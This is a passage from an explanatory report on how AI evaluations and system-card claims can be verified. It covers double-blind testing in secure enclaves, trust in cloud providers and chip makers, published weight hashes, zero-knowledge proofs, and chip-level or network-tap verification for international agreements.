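4. Each party reads and approves the other's code. Either can black out trade secrets, but OpenMined's software then checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
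5. Once both parties have approved, the enclave runs the test. It encrypts its memory with a temporary key and destroys the key when it stops.
6. The enclave releases the results to whichever party the two sides agreed on. In AVERI's test, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff graded them.

A party's request for an attestation also includes a fresh random number, which the enclave must repeat in its reply. Otherwise an operator could replay an old attestation from the expected software while running different software.

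OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial of an earlier version of the method, which OpenMined ran with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. They tested GPT-2, an old open-weight model, on five entries from a public biology dataset, so a leak from the enclave would have exposed nothing secret. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect one organisation's closed model and another's secret questions at the same time.

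### What the result establishes

If the enclave works as intended, the tester knows that the agreed code ran on the weights the developer uploaded and that nobody altered the answers. The tester also knows that the model could not have seen the questions beforehand, unless they leaked some other way. MLCommons supplied questions that no model had ever processed.

The method also makes it harder to publish only the best of many attempts. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. If 27 equally good versions took a test with a typical random error of one point, the best would score about two points too high on average. In a double-blind test, the tester has to approve each run and so can count the attempts.

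Running a test in an enclave does not improve its questions, so a model could pass a perfectly secret test because the questions were too easy. Secrecy makes this harder to discover, because outside experts cannot examine the questions and have to trust AVERI's and Singapore's judgement. The testers could let experts check the test later by publishing a hash of the questions before the run and the questions themselves once they no longer needed them.

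The result also applies only to the uploaded weights, and Trask and colleagues describe no check that Google's customers get the same weights. A dishonest developer could upload a version with extra safety training and sell another. A tester could send some less sensitive questions to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers, but a difference might come from the public service's filters instead of its weights.

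The participants focused on showing that the method works. Trask and colleagues do not report Gemini's scores, so the pilot added little to what outsiders know about the model. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google, and the rest work for organisations that took part.

### Trusting Google and the chip makers

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement of the pilot, states without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Isaac, Messing and Lum also contributed to the joint paper, which is more cautious.

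Some of Google's code for running Gemini was not inspected. To make all of it open to inspection or automatic checking, Google would have had to rebuild parts of it from open-source components, which the participants considered too much work for a pilot. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The uninspected code could, in principle, have copied AVERI's questions to somewhere Google could read them, although other parts of the enclave's software might have stopped it.

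The participants also could not fully check the enclave's operating system. Its source code is public, but building the exact version that ran requires private signing keys, so an outsider cannot rebuild it and confirm that the hashes match.

A more basic weakness of the pilot was that Google was both the cloud company and the company from which AVERI was hiding its questions. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to defeat an enclave, but this is less reassuring when the cloud company isn't neutral. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation.

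Google had little reason to cheat in a trial that used a small model and had few consequences, all harmless, but it would have more reason if the result could delay an expensive release. Running the enclave in another company's cloud would separate the model's developer from the enclave's host, though Google would then have to trust that company with its encrypted weights.

Testers also have to trust the chip makers. The processor's lowest layers of software are secret, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard to target one victim. But if the manufacturer's keys leaked, an attacker could forge attestations.

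Accidental bugs in the software that runs on the chip are a more ordinary danger. Meta uses secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), to let AI summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta reading them. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports finding 28 problems in the system. Eight were serious, and some could have let attackers bypass its privacy protections.

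A Chinese institute that wanted to test Gemini this way would rely on Google, Intel and Nvidia, all American companies. As commercial rivals, they may have little reason to collude, but the US government has authority over all three. An enclave makes it safer for a developer to agree to a foreign test, but an export order like the one of June 2026 could still block it.

### The cost of a double-blind test

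Encryption slows the computer only slightly. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate of less than 5%. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, give 5% to 7% for ordinary use. They work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave computing and so benefits if the slowdown looks small.

The enclave slows testing more when testers examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tried this with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia chips. The enclave made the work 33% slower, so a ten-hour test would take more than 13 hours. The inspection software made the processor send instructions to the AI chips one by one, rather than in the usual long sequence, and the enclave had to encrypt each exchange.

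Trask and colleagues found that the time people spend on legal agreements and code review now delays double-blind tests more than computing does, though they give no figures for either. They hope standard procedures will eventually remove most of this work.

Model size is another obstacle. The H100 in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May verification workshop held by the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, notes that the most powerful models need several terabytes. Just loading a two-terabyte model would take at least 25 such chips, and the enclave would have to protect the connections between them. The Pour Demain trial shows that eight chips can work together, but testers have yet to show that the method suits the largest closed models.

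### Matching the tested model to the one in use

Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, proposes a way to check whether customers are using the model described in a card. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) observes that the "Model 4.5" people use today may not be the "Model 4.5" they use tomorrow. Under her proposal, the developer publishes a hash of every version it deploys, records the card's tests in an enclave, and deposits the model so that others can check it later.

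In the invented warship example, the classifier's developer, the mapping institute, publishes the hash 4f9a for version 2. (Real hashes are much longer.) An enclave then records that the model with hash 4f9a missed 500 of 4,000 warships, or 12.5%, and keeps all the answers along with hashes of the images.

A month later the institute retrains the classifier to run faster but still calls it version 2. The hash changes to b27c, because even a trivial change to the weights produces a completely different hash. A foreign navy can now see that the tests in the card do not apply to the new model, but it cannot tell whether the new model is better or worse.

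The institute has also deposited the original model with a trustee, who will release it on a date or under conditions set in advance. Tang suggests, for example, waiting until public models are more dangerous than it is in every respect that people track. Anyone can then compute the released model's hash, which will not match 4f9a if the institute deposited a different model. If the hash matches, they can run the same images and see whether the model misses the same 500 ships.

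The weak point is the period before the release, when the institute could show customers the hash 4f9a while running b27c. Tang wants developers to run models so that the same input always gives the same answer. Someone with the deposited model could then repeat a customer's query later and compare the answers. A customer who saved some answers could therefore expose the switch, but perhaps only years afterwards.

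A developer could expose such a switch sooner by attaching to each answer a signature that links it to particular weights. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype of such a system. Developers also have their own reason to want signatures, which would help them notice if an employee or intruder had tampered with a model.

Hashes of the weights are not enough for a system card, because a developer can change its filters or standing instructions without changing the weights. The developer would need to publish a hash for each part of the system that affects the card's claims.

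A developer could also make an enclave's record selective by trying the tests privately, keeping the version that did best, and recording only that run. Outsiders could prevent this by choosing some of the questions after the developer publishes the hash. The prospect of a later check still makes a false card riskier to publish, although a company may care little about a scandal five years away.

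### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. It lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. A developer could publish a hash of its weights, run the model, and prove that those weights produced a particular answer. The reader could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the computer that made it.

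Such proofs require a lot of computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* warns that they slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. At a slowdown of 1,000 times, an hour of testing would take almost six weeks. This makes the method impractical for a full set of tests on a leading model, but a developer could prove a few answers that its rivals had picked at random.

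The computation needed to produce these proofs has been falling. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes progress over the previous two years that makes it increasingly plausible that leading models could produce proofs in real time within a few years. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could also cover the training of leading models.

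A proof covers only the computation, so it could establish that a model gave a safe answer to a question, but not that the question was a good test of whether the model was dangerous.

### Chips that report on their own work

For states, some researchers want to build verification into AI chips. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on the idea, discusses adding a small "guarantee processor" to each chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would produce verifiable statements about what the chip had done, and could also enforce rules about what the chip did next.

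Such chips could support some claims in a card, if both sides trusted them.

| Claim in a card | What the chips could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Training used a stated amount of computing | How much work the declared chips did | Work on undeclared chips |
| The developer ran the listed tests on the final model | Which tests ran on weights with a given hash | Whether the tests were hard enough |
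| Customers use the model in the card | The hash of the weights on the chips that serve them | Filters that run on other computers |
| The developer has no stronger model | That no declared chip trained one | Secret data centres |

The first and last rows matter most to a rival, because testing a model's weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4, answers neither question. Chips could provide some of the missing evidence without an inspector having to read the company's files.

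### Why each side would have to trust the hardware

The country checking a chip's report and the country using the chip would have different fears. If China built the guarantee processors for its own data centres, American officials could suspect that the processors reported whatever Beijing wanted. If the United States built them instead, Chinese officials could suspect that they leaked secrets or let Washington shut the data centres down.

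Publishing the design would not rule out deliberate weaknesses either. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, both of which experts could read. They think weaknesses in a chip's physical defences might be even harder to spot, because that field is less developed than cryptography.

Aarne and Petrie consider several ways to build trust. Countries could review an existing design together, or create a new one and make each other justify every choice. If they trusted each other too little for that, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the two processors would have to produce the same output. If one gave a false report, the outputs would differ and the device could lock itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% of the chip's cost to 10%,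 which they think would be tolerable.

Matching processors would protect each side from the other's lies, but if the device locks when the processors disagree, either bloc could disable the other's chips by deliberately making its own processor disagree. The designers would have to limit that power before a government would depend on such chips in a crisis.

Even a device with a sound design could be compromised during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose having representatives of each bloc watch production, much as arms inspectors watch declared sites, and taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examine one device in 1,000 and always recognise a compromised one, their chance of catching the cheating depends on how many devices the cheater has altered.

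| Compromised devices | Chance that inspectors examine at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Secretly training a large model would require many compromised chips, so sampling offers reasonable protection against it, but stealing a model may require only one. A developer worried about theft would therefore need much stronger protection than a rival worried about secret training.

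### Verification without mutually trusted chips

New chips would take years to design and install, and existing data centres would still contain the old ones. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper MIRI published in June 2026, proposes equipment that countries could quickly add to these data centres.

Devices called network taps would copy the data passing between the machines. The data centre's owner would commit to these records in advance, so it could not change them later. The other side would choose a random sample and have a separate computer, cut off from all networks, repeat the work. If the owner claimed its chips had been answering customers' questions but they had been training a new model, the repeated work should not match the records.

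Each country would still need to trust some equipment, but mostly its own. The fast computers that repeat the work would be separate from the small, simple devices that compare results and control what information leaves. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post on this kind of design, makes an exception for analogue components that both sides can inspect. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the repeated runs if they came to require little enough computation.

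Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because an AI chip may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the tiny rounding differences can eventually change a model's answer. This could make a data centre appear to have broken the rules when it hadn't. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes this problem.

Sensors outside the chips could provide another check. Training a model may draw power in a different pattern from answering customers' questions, and researchers are working on telling the two apart. A power meter gives much less detail than a network tap but reveals fewer secrets. This could help with the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, in which the monitoring one state needs exposes too much about the other.

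Rival states cannot simply adopt Google's method. Lawfare published an argument that the technology behind enclaves is "probably enough to get us started" with checks between AI companies and oversight bodies. But a government that controls a data centre can spend years attacking the chips inside it, and *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that the chips' attestations are unlikely to be enough on their own against such an opponent.

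*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that workable ways to verify international agreements exist and that investing in them now would lower their cost and security risks. However, monitoring declared data centres would not reveal a secret one. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose tracking chips from the factory onwards and relying on intelligence agencies to look for hidden sites, as those agencies already do for nuclear technology.
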